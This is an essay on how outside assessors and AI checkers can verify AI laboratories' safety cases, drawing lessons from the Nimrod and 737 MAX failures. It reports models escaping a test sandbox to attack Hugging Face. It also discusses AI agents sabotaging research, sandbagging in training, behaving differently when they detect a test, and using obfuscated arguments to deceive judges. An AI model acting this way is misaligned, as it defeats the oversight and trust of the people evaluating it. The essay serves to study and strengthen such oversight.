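Anthropic says it is funding Accenture's work directly because it is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can assess other developers. Anthropic also says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. These points explain why Anthropic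 started with direct funding, but they do not remove the conflict of interest while Accenture is doing the work.

A second evaluator with different ties would help more. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it was in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties can also bias an assessor, but METR and Accenture would have different reasons to be lenient. Their agreement would therefore be stronger evidence than agreement between two firms that both sell Claude.

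By mid-October Anthropic had granted METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He said they would have to read risk reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results while designing their own tests. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

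Krell has a point about the workload. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months and covered a single published argument. At that rate, six people working full time could do about four reviews in a quarter, with little time left for anything else. At OpenAI, the METR investigators looking into the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own. A small team can still find important faults, but it should list in its report the areas it did not check, because readers may otherwise assume it found no faults there.

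### Who can insist on access

The arrangements at both companies are voluntary. Leaders of the major laboratories signed an accord at the White House in September that commits them to using independent external auditors. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support those commitments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they can tell the public.

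The Frontier Model Forum's guidance also lets developers decide when and how deeply to engage assessors, based on what seems most likely to produce useful results. This is sensible for planning tests, since the developer knows when a model is ready. It is less suitable for checking the developer's own conduct, because a company that chooses the time and subject can keep assessors away from its weakest areas.

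Public authorities can question AI companies without being invited. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI laboratories, and California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over documents that an embedded assessor could only request. But a lawsuit usually comes after something has gone wrong and may take years, so it can't replace a check before training or release.

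A law could give AI assessors a right to company records and to explanations from staff, as company law already does for financial auditors. It could also require one outside body to judge whether the separate assessments together support the safety case, and to sign that judgment.

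## Failures at the boundaries between teams

An outside body can approve a whole safety case without having examined it. This happened with the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft whose safety case missed the fault that later destroyed one of the fleet. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator caught a dangerous change to the flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2026, AI laboratories had problems with tests that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world.

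### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, explained in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. The crew could not reach that part of the fuselage, and it had no automatic fire suppression. The design flaws dated from about 1969, when manufacturers fitted a hot-air duct, about 1979, when they added another system to it, and about 1989, when they installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

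From September 2002, regulations required safety cases for military aircraft. The Nimrod's cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Three organisations worked on it between 2001 and 2005:

- BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, identified and assessed the hazards in the first two phases.
- The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team managed BAE's work and dealt with the remaining hazards in a third phase.
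- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

The inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Haddon-Cave says in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Both groups included Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

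The project team relied on BAE to analyse the hazards and on QinetiQ to notice if the analysis was poor. QinetiQ relied on what BAE told it at the meetings, and the aircrews relied on all three.

The people relying on this work could have checked part of it without specialist knowledge. It takes an aircraft engineer to judge whether fuel could reach a hot duct, but anyone can see that a hazard is marked "Open". A reader who picked five hazards at random would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one open one.

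Nobody did even this simple check properly. Haddon-Cave found that the project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, without adequate supervision, and had not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent someone who had not been adequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, then approved the work without reading any of the reports, so it could hardly question BAE closely about them. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the inquiry's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

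They had little motive to ask, because they widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. A third or fourth organisation that shared this mistaken belief would have added little to the checking. A long flying record is weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, particularly one that depends on equipment fitted partway through that record. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

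The ministry was also under pressure to save money. UKMAMS OBA's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a copy of one chapter of the inquiry's report, describes a target for the ministry's logistics organisation to reduce output costs by 20% between 2000 and the 2005/06 financial year. Under that pressure it is easy to skip reading several thick reports line by line, though the cuts do not explain why BAE concealed the gaps.

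The project team eventually took responsibility for the outstanding hazards. But it misjudged the fire risk, H73, classing it as "Tolerable" on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered inadequate and unrealistic.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and the duct was already on BAE's list. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so the inquiry could only identify the most likely source of the fuel, but a proper assessment of H73 would not have needed to predict the exact source.

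### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface at the tail. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected in 2019 that MCAS had reacted to a single faulty sensor, which wrongly indicated that the aircraft was entering a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

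The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 and later asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had done so. The team published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). An independent chairman led 28 members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. The FAA members had not worked on the certification.

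The FAA can let a manufacturer's engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that did this. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. At first the FAA let Boeing accept about 40% of the certification plans for the 737 MAX, and it delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated that to Boeing too.

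The reviewers complained that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. They did not object to delegation itself, since most aviation authorities use it.

MCAS also changed during the project. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, and an earlier version already flew on a military tanker. In flight tests the 737 MAX handled unacceptably near a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, wrote that it had gone from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. Several groups worked from documents that did not fully describe the new version:

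| Who | What they relied on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of Boeing's safety assessment | An assessment based on Revision C of the software requirements | The low speeds, which Boeing added in Revision D |
| FAA engineers | Certification documents and a summary of the hazard analysis | A clear account of what MCAS did, which signals it used and how far it could move the stabiliser |
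| The FAA board that assessed pilot training | The draft operating manual for crews | The description of MCAS, which had come out of the draft |
| Airline pilots | Their manuals and training | Enough about MCAS to recognise a malfunction |

Boeing's final software followed Revision E of the requirements. Anyone with both documents could have noticed that the safety assessment stopped at Revision C, though only an engineer could have said whether the difference mattered. Boeing did consider the low-speed change, but it decided that high speed was the critical case and wrongly concluded that the assessment needed no update.

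The FAA lacked much of the information it needed to correct that answer. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, information about MCAS reached "disconnected groups" in fragments. Some FAA staff may have attended briefings on it, but the reviewers could not tell what the briefings covered. The hazard analysis arrived too late to influence the design, and its most important assumptions appeared only in Boeing's internal documents. Boeing's engineers had not presented MCAS as new, partly because the tanker already had a version of it.

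One of those assumptions was that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move just over one degree in that time, which Boeing's engineers thought a pilot could easily overcome. The movement would double if the pilot took eight seconds. The engineers also assumed that the crew would correct the stabiliser after each activation, and therefore that repeated activations would be no worse than one.

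The four-second response time came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no studies that supported it, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times even for events they expected. The figure was an interface assumption between the aircraft's designers and its pilots. Timing ordinary airline pilots in a simulator as they responded to a false sensor reading, with all its alarms, would have partly checked it. Boeing had carried over from earlier aircraft its assumptions about how crews respond to such readings, and had not fully assessed the workload once MCAS was added.

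Nobody produced a safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had an analysis of how failures combine across the aircraft, but for these sensors it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. That case already counted as catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore missed that false readings from one sensor alone had become dangerous. A single fault is usually more likely than two at once, so the milder case could well have deserved more attention than the worst one.

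The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design of MCAS. This judgement was easier to make once they knew what had gone wrong, but they gave a specific reason for it. They thought that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, the staff would probably have asked for a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser, and that the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's main control over the nose.

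### AI tests that were supposed to be isolated

When a laboratory tests whether a model can attack computers, the people who write the test assume that the model cannot reach computers outside the test environment. The infrastructure team or an outside supplier is responsible for that isolation. If that isolation fails, the model can attack real computers during the test.

OpenAI's testers relied on the test environment to contain the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face depended on it too, but a company cannot check the safeguards around someone else's test.

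A red team can partly check for this kind of failure by attacking the environment before the real test, using a model about as capable as the one under test. OpenAI's September guidelines call for something similar. The check has to be repeated as models improve, because a newer model may escape an environment that contained an earlier one.

Tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google that involved the contractor Irregular also went wrong in 2026. Using a contractor adds a boundary between two companies to the one between testers and infrastructure staff. Responsibility for such a failure depends on which side had agreed to isolate the test, and on whether both sides understood that agreement the same way.

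Two teams may each assume that the other has taken a precaution, as in this invented example. Suppose the company behind the AI assistant hires a contractor to find out whether a model can break into computers. The contractor supplies dummy computers as targets, and the company runs the model. The contractor's plan assumes that the company has cut the model off from the internet, while the company's plan assumes that the contractor has put the targets in a sealed network. Their agreement promises "an isolated environment", and both sign it in good faith because each believes that the other is providing the isolation.

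Before the test, staff could run a harmless program in the model's place that tries to contact an outside server the company owns. If the server receives a message, the environment is not isolated. This check takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of AI. But a clean result covers only the routes the program tried, and a capable model might find others, so the check is much better at finding missing isolation than weak isolation. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like a case of weak isolation, since the models escaped an environment meant to contain them.

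### How a warning loses force

In all these arrangements, someone in one team might see the danger and fail to convince another team. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes how this happens in software companies. The paper is about ethical concerns, such as privacy and discrimination, but many safety warnings have the same form. They combine a technical detail with a judgement about its consequences, and colleagues may regard the speaker as an expert only on the technical detail. They may then give the warning less weight, which Gogoll calls "credibility attenuation".

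Suppose an engineer on the assistant's monitoring team notices that the software copes badly with slang. She warns that an attacker could use this to get help with a weapon unnoticed. Gogoll describes four ways in which such a warning can weaken:

- Colleagues reframe it as a technical matter, for example by asking her to measure how often the software misses slang.
- They pass it to the biosecurity team, without the technical details that made the problem visible.
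- They dismiss it as overreach, because judging attackers is not her job.
- She expects one of these responses next time, so she says nothing.

Gogoll represents uptake as a number between 0 and 1, and a warning affects a decision only if its uptake reaches some threshold. His sketch covers one message from one person to another, but it can easily be extended to several departments. If a warning's uptake starts at 1 and falls by 20% at each handover, it is 0.64 after two handovers and about 0.51 after three. With a threshold of 0.6, the warning would affect the decision in a company with two handovers but not in one with three.

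Attenuation is the last of three obstacles in his account. The first is that relevant facts are spread across different people, so nobody can see how they fit together. The second is that people who have the facts may not recognise what they mean, because their profession classifies the issue as something else. In his example, ten ethical issues bear on a decision. Someone is in a position to see six of them, people recognise three, and only one of the ten affects the decision.

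Gogoll's own numbers contradict his claim that removing one obstacle while leaving the others in place brings no net improvement. If colleagues fully accepted every warning, all three recognised issues would affect the decision instead of one, and the share missed would fall from 90% to 70%. His claim that no single remedy would stop issues from being missed altogether is better supported.

Credibility attenuation only partly fits the Nimrod case. BAE identified a fire hazard without properly assessing it, and the project team ended up recording it as a tolerable risk, which resembles reframing. But nobody discounted an engineer for speaking outside her field, and the project team's mistake was to trust BAE too much. BAE also deliberately hid the gaps in its assessment, whereas Gogoll explains failures that can happen even when everyone means well. A better example is a 1998 report on the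 Nimrod, which warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on an old aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry did not sufficiently heed this warning in the years of cuts that followed.

On the 737 MAX, the first two obstacles explain more than the third. The facts about MCAS were scattered, and Boeing's engineers classified it as a familiar system. Working conditions could also have weakened a warning. Boeing engineers who approved work for the FAA had to try to resolve problems within Boeing first. They could contact the FAA directly only on narrow technical questions, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on these engineers. These conditions could have led to the silence that Gogoll describes, but they are not evidence that anyone gave a specific warning about MCAS that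 was then weakened.

The account is least useful for explaining the AI tests. If two organisations each think the other has isolated a test, the misunderstanding can persist without anyone raising a doubt. Attenuation of warnings would matter only if somebody had questioned the isolation beforehand and been ignored. Warnings also do not always weaken as they are passed on. Researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra reached OpenAI's leaders, and the company cancelled the release.

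### Which remedies would have worked

A reader with little expertise could have checked for each kind of failure. They could have looked for open hazards, compared two revision letters or tried to send a message out of a test environment. These checks would not have shown how to fix the problem, but each could have led someone to ask an expert about it.

However, the information was in a different place in each case. The Nimrod's open hazards were in reports that the project team and QinetiQ could read. For MCAS, someone had to combine several documents, some of which stayed inside Boeing. Documents can't establish that an AI test is isolated, because they record only what people intended, so someone has to try the connection.

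These differences affect how well each remedy would have worked:

| Remedy | Nimrod | 737 MAX | AI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each interface assumption | Probably not enough, since the project team took on H73 and misjudged it | Probably, if the owner had to show that the safety assessment covered the final software | Yes where each side relied on the other for isolation; no where the isolation was too weak |
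| An end-to-end test | Unlikely, because someone would first have had to suspect the duct | Probably, with airline pilots, a false sensor reading and every alarm | Yes for an open connection; less reliably for a barrier that a capable model can defeat |
| A reviewer of the whole | Yes, if the reviewer had read the reports and questioned H73 | Probably, if she had received the full description of MCAS | She could find that nobody was responsible for isolation, but not whether it worked |

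Contracts between the parts of a safety argument would help most with the first remedy, because they require each side to write down its assumptions. They would have helped less in the Nimrod case, where BAE misled the others about what it had finished. An owner is harder to mislead if they have to produce evidence and not just sign.

QinetiQ already acted as something like an overall reviewer for the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave recommended bringing safety cases back inside the ministry and renaming them "Risk Cases", so that the people responsible for the aircraft would do more of the thinking themselves. He also called for an independent airworthiness authority. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including this one, according to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

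The reviewers of the 737 MAX's certification wanted regulators to assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew. They also recommended that the FAA reject any description of a function that is scattered across several documents. At Boeing, each system team did both the design and the related safety assessment. The reviewers thought manufacturers should have a safety group that is independent of the designers and has the authority to influence the design.

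None of these remedies works unless somebody is willing to stop the process. The Nimrod project team could have declined to sign off BAE's work in 2004. Declining would have been easier under a rule that prohibited handover while any hazard was open, unless a named person had agreed to resolve it by a fixed date, with evidence that someone else would check. The equivalent rule for an AI laboratory and its contractor would prohibit testing a model's ability to attack computers until one of them has confirmed in writing that the test environment is isolated and the other has tried to send a message out of it.

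## AI systems as checkers

Many of the checks that people skipped on the Nimrod and the 737 MAX needed more patience than expertise. Language models can do this kind of work quickly, and there is a lot of it. The safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may comment on the presentation and neglect the reasoning.

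### What AI systems already check

AI systems already do several kinds of checking in and around the laboratories, and people check their output to varying degrees. OpenAI recommended three of the uses below in its September guidelines, according to The Indian Express. The best evidence on whether models can propose defeaters comes from university experiments, so it doesn't show what laboratories rely on.

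| Task | Documented use | Who checks the AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing training data | OpenAI's guidelines call for AI agents to clean up training tasks | Staff, through manual review and quality checks |
| Attacking test environments | The same guidelines call for partly trained models to attack the sandbox and services such as an internet cache | The developer, which analyses the safety of the exercise and closes any gaps |
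| Reading transcripts | METR's investigators used AI agents to analyse records of the Hugging Face attack | The investigators, who considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than their own |
| Rating results | Automatic graders mark a model's work during training at OpenAI | Developers, who adjust the graders to penalise cheating |
| Proposing defeaters | University experiments | The researchers, who compare the results with defeaters that people wrote |

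A person can check a fault that an AI system reports much more easily than a clean result. If an agent flags a training task that rewards cheating, an engineer can open the task and see whether it does. If the agent passes 10,000 other tasks, she would have to read them all to be sure it was right, since a small sample could easily miss a rare fault. How much a team can rely on a clean result therefore depends on how well the system catches faults.

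### Finding defeaters

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) ran an early test of whether a language model could find the same defeaters as human analysts. They used two safety cases. One was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and had 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other was a fragment about whether a small drone has enough charge to complete its mission, and had six claims and 20 defeaters. They told GPT-3.5 to act as an expert safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time, with no examples and no information about the system. Two researchers independently compared its answers with the analysts' defeaters.

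The model fully identified more than half of the defeaters in each case and partly identified more than a third. It missed 17 altogether, fewer than 15%. When the researchers asked for more defeaters for the drone, it produced five feasible ones that the analysts had overlooked, including that the drone might have to keep dodging birds. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz don't say what share of the suggestions were useless, which matters to an analyst who has to read them all. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) concerns ways to separate useful suggestions from useless ones automatically, which would save time but make the analyst rely on another program.

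The 17 misses are more worrying than one might expect from their number, because the model had trouble with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since the system might mistake a similar one for it, but the model did not. Mismatched interface assumptions are often unstated. The model also received only one claim at a time, so it could not have found a mismatch between two claims, such as the one in the invented release, where neither security nor monitoring covers a stolen password.

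Yu and colleagues gave models a larger part of the reviewing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, used the rules to write prompts, and had four models review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models detected and described some real faults, but they sometimes made things up or wrote comments too general to help the developers. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews.

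They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A review could do well on all three and still miss a fault that invalidates the case. Companies have since released much more capable models than any in these two studies, so the error rates are probably out of date. But anyone deciding how far to rely on a current model still needs to know how many serious faults it misses.

### When more reviewers add little evidence

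A company can run a hundred copies of a model almost as easily as one, but having them all review a safety case may add little to a single review, because language models often make the same mistakes. If every copy finds nothing wrong, the case may look better supported than it is.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A laboratory that uses a rival's model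 as a second reviewer therefore gains some independence, but less than it might expect from a different company's model. A model that checks the work of a closely related model is likely to accept mistakes it would have made itself.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, asks when another AI report adds any evidence at all. (In computer security, a Sybil attack is one in which a single participant pretends to be many.) Suppose R is the set of reports a company already has, Z is a new report, and Θ is the fact in question, such as whether the monitoring works. Bara calls Z an epistemic Sybil extension if

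I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

So someone who already has R learns nothing more about Θ from Z, though the new report may use different words and give a different argument. For example, ten agents might each review the monitoring trial after reading the same summary of it. If the summary doesn't mention that the trial included no slang, all ten reviews could miss that gap, and at worst the last nine add nothing to the first.

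The company generally can't tell from the reports whether the reviewers judged independently, so it has to know how they worked. Suppose two reviewers, each right 70% of the time, both report that a claim holds, and the claim was as likely to be true as false before they started. If the second reviewer copied the first, the claim is 70% likely to be true. If they judged independently, it is about 84% likely, because the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

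Bara tested the effect with a small language model that read invented memos about companies' quarterly revenue. The model had to do some arithmetic to get the total, and the figures in each memo differed somewhat from the true revenue. Bara combined the model's estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one reading of one memo, but only 26% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo, because the range had become far too narrow. With 16 readings of one memo, the range contained the true revenue 40% of the time, compared with 93% for one reading each of 16 different memos.

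The shared memo was part of the problem, but the model also tended to misread it in the same way each time. Bara estimated the correlation between these reading errors at about 0.72. Under Bara's formula and measurements, 32 readings of one memo contain about as much information as 1.2 readings of separate memos, and that figure would stay below 1.25 however many readings were added.

Looking for near-duplicates among the reports did not help either. Bara used a program that grouped similar reports to estimate how many sources they came from. Its average estimate shifted by 1.4 when Bara changed only the wording of the explanations, but by 0.04 when the true number of sources went from one to four.

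These results come from one small model and one artificial task with deliberately artificial changes of wording, so the exact figures won't carry over to safety cases, but the practical lesson probably will. A company should record what each AI reviewer read, which model it used and who wrote its prompt, and should vary these before adding more copies. A different model reading the raw records of the monitoring trial is probably more useful than nine extra copies reading the summary. Bara points out that even a complete record of sources cannot rule out a hidden common cause. The same textbook in two models' training data could be such a cause.

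Extra copies are still useful for finding faults. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a particular defeater, 60 runs have about a 95% chance of finding it at least once. A person can then judge the defeater on its merits, however many runs missed it. But the company would be wrong to count the runs that found nothing as independent evidence for the case. It would also be wrong to use the overlap between two copies' findings to estimate how many flaws remain, because the copies would tend to find the same ones.

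### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

AI systems could also write parts of a safety case, and some of their arguments may be too long or technical for people to follow. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to judge such arguments, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In a later version, a debater that makes a complicated claim has to split it into smaller ones. Its opponent picks one to dispute, and the process repeats until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, as long as the opponent can find any faulty step.

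Barnes and Christiano explained in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) why the opponent may be unable to find the flaw in a dishonest debater's argument. The dishonest debater can split a false claim into many steps that each look sound, so that nobody can find the flawed one. The opponent may know for other reasons that the conclusion is false, and therefore that some step is wrong, but not which one. The dishonest debater may not know either, so cross-examination won't reveal it.

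Suppose an AI system argues in 200 steps that a change to the monitoring software is safe, and exactly one step is wrong. If the opponent doesn't know which one, it can only say that each step is 99.5% likely to be right. A judge who checks 20 steps has only a one in ten chance of finding the mistake. She can't reject every long argument, because some are sound. She also can't rely on the opponent's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could claim the same about a sound argument.

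Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues in the same way on that smaller claim, until it reaches a question that the judge can settle directly.

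The estimator does not have to find the flaw. In the example, it could give each of the 200 steps a 99.5% probability of being correct. These estimates imply one mistake on average, so if the conclusion depends on every step, the argument does not establish it. To defend the argument, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are too low, which it can't do reliably without knowing where the flaw is.

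A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a sound argument by lowering each probability so slightly that the prover could not show any single estimate to be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover has a stable argument, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the verdict on the main one. A chain of 200 steps that must all hold is not stable, but an argument with several independent routes to its conclusion might be. Similarly, the invented release is more secure because the tests and the monitoring back each other up.

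Under this assumption, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The protocol also requires the judge to answer the small questions at the end well enough. If a true claim has no stable argument, an honest prover may be unable to establish it, so a company might have to hold back a safe release. The proof is about idealised debaters, and real models may not play well enough for it to apply.

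Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) show where such a method would fit in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to make it honest, and continues training it while it is in use. The safety case rests on four claims:

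- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

An agent that could win with obfuscated arguments could be good at the game without being honest, so the claim that skill implies honesty needs a protocol that prevents such wins. An agent might also hold back during training, so the sketch requires guarantees that training explores enough of what the agent could do. Because the agent would be only mostly honest, the argument could justify relying on it for work where one false answer does little damage, but not for decisions where one could cause a catastrophe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues list open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument was convincing. Human reviewers would still have to judge the four claims,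 so debate would change what they examine but not replace them.

### Who answers for an opaque checker

The company also needs somebody to answer for an AI checker's mistakes. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that nobody fully can. She starts from the view, shared by Hardwig and many other philosophers, that collaborative science needs trust in people who can take responsibility for their work. On this view, a scientist may use an instrument she does not understand if somebody else understands it and answers for it, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers.

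Many AI systems don't fit this arrangement, because even their developers can't fully understand how they reach their results. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible to know everything relevant about it. An executive who can't assess the virologists' review can ask another virologist, but she can't find anyone who fully understands the AI reviewer. Experts can check the small core of a proof assistant by reading it, but they can't check a large neural network that way. Koskinen describes a printed patch of psychedelic colours that made image classifiers identify whatever was in front of them as a toaster. A scientist would notice that mistake but might well miss a less absurd one.

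Koskinen agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opaque systems cause no difficulty when scientists use them only to come up with hypotheses, and then justify the hypotheses by other means. That would cover an AI system that proposes defeaters for people to assess, but not one whose clean result the company cites as evidence.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies to Koskinen that people can take responsibility for something without fully understanding it. Parents are usually liable for damage their three-year-old causes, though they don't know everything that goes on in the child's brain. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, so by Koskinen's standard nobody could take responsibility for an ordinary human judgement. Peters thinks it is enough that people can design, monitor and control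 a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He also worries that Koskinen's view would let developers disclaim responsibility for a system by pointing out that it is opaque.

The comparison with parents does not support Peters's argument well enough, because a parent who pays for a broken window does not thereby vouch for what the child says. In her response, quoted in *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024), Koskinen made the related point that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for a tool even if they cannot take informed responsibility for its results as knowledge.

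The comparison with human thinking is harder to answer. Koskinen responded that scientists can publish everything others need to judge whether a conclusion is valid. Peters gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She can point to the plaques, describe her training and cite her record, but she can't prove that nothing else influenced her. Researchers can offer similar reasons for an AI system's output and partly test them, for instance by hiding the features that supposedly mattered and seeing whether performance drops. Peters concedes that current methods of explaining AI systems may still need much improvement, and suggests that trust should come in degrees.

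*Of opaque oracles*, an article in *Synthese*, argues that scientists who rely on an AI system need convincing empirical evidence that it is reliable for their purpose, and trustworthy researchers who evaluated it properly, but that nobody has to understand all of it. The article's main example is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins.

AlphaFold2 was relatively easy to test because researchers could compare its predictions with protein structures that laboratories had already measured. No company has a comparable set of AI safety cases whose flaws are all known. A company could plant errors in safety cases, but an AI reviewer would have to catch about 300 in a row before the company could be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 1% of such errors. A capable model might also recognise the planted errors as a test and behave differently on real ones,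 which isn't a concern with AlphaFold2 because it only predicts protein structures.

### Approving a case that AI systems helped to check

Suppose the company behind the hypothetical assistant runs a limited trial. An AI system reads all 100,000 conversations and reports that the assistant gave no dangerous help. The executive has to decide how much this result supports releasing the assistant.

Koskinen's argument implies that nobody can give an informed guarantee of the result, so the executive should treat it as unchecked unless people can support it in some other way. Staff could read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations. If they found nothing dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 100 of the 100,000 were dangerous. People can vouch for that finding, but it is much weaker than the AI system's result, and a single dangerous conversation might cause a catastrophe. Applied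 strictly, Koskinen's standard would therefore rule out relying on checks that are too large for people to do.

On Peters's view, the head of monitoring could sign for the result if her team had chosen, tested and supervised the system properly. She would be answerable if they had not, even though she could not explain each of the system's 100,000 judgements. Because trust comes in degrees, she should say in her statement how confident she is and why.

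If reliability is what matters, the executive should ask how many planted dangerous conversations the system caught, whether they resembled real ones, and who ran the evaluation. She would have to trust the evaluators, but she would not need anyone who understands the network. Reliability seems the most workable standard for a check on this scale, as long as a named person is also responsible for the evaluation. The safety case can list the AI system's reading and the staff's sample as separate evidence. If the system turns out to miss a certain kind of attack, the company will know which claims have lost support and which the sample still supports.
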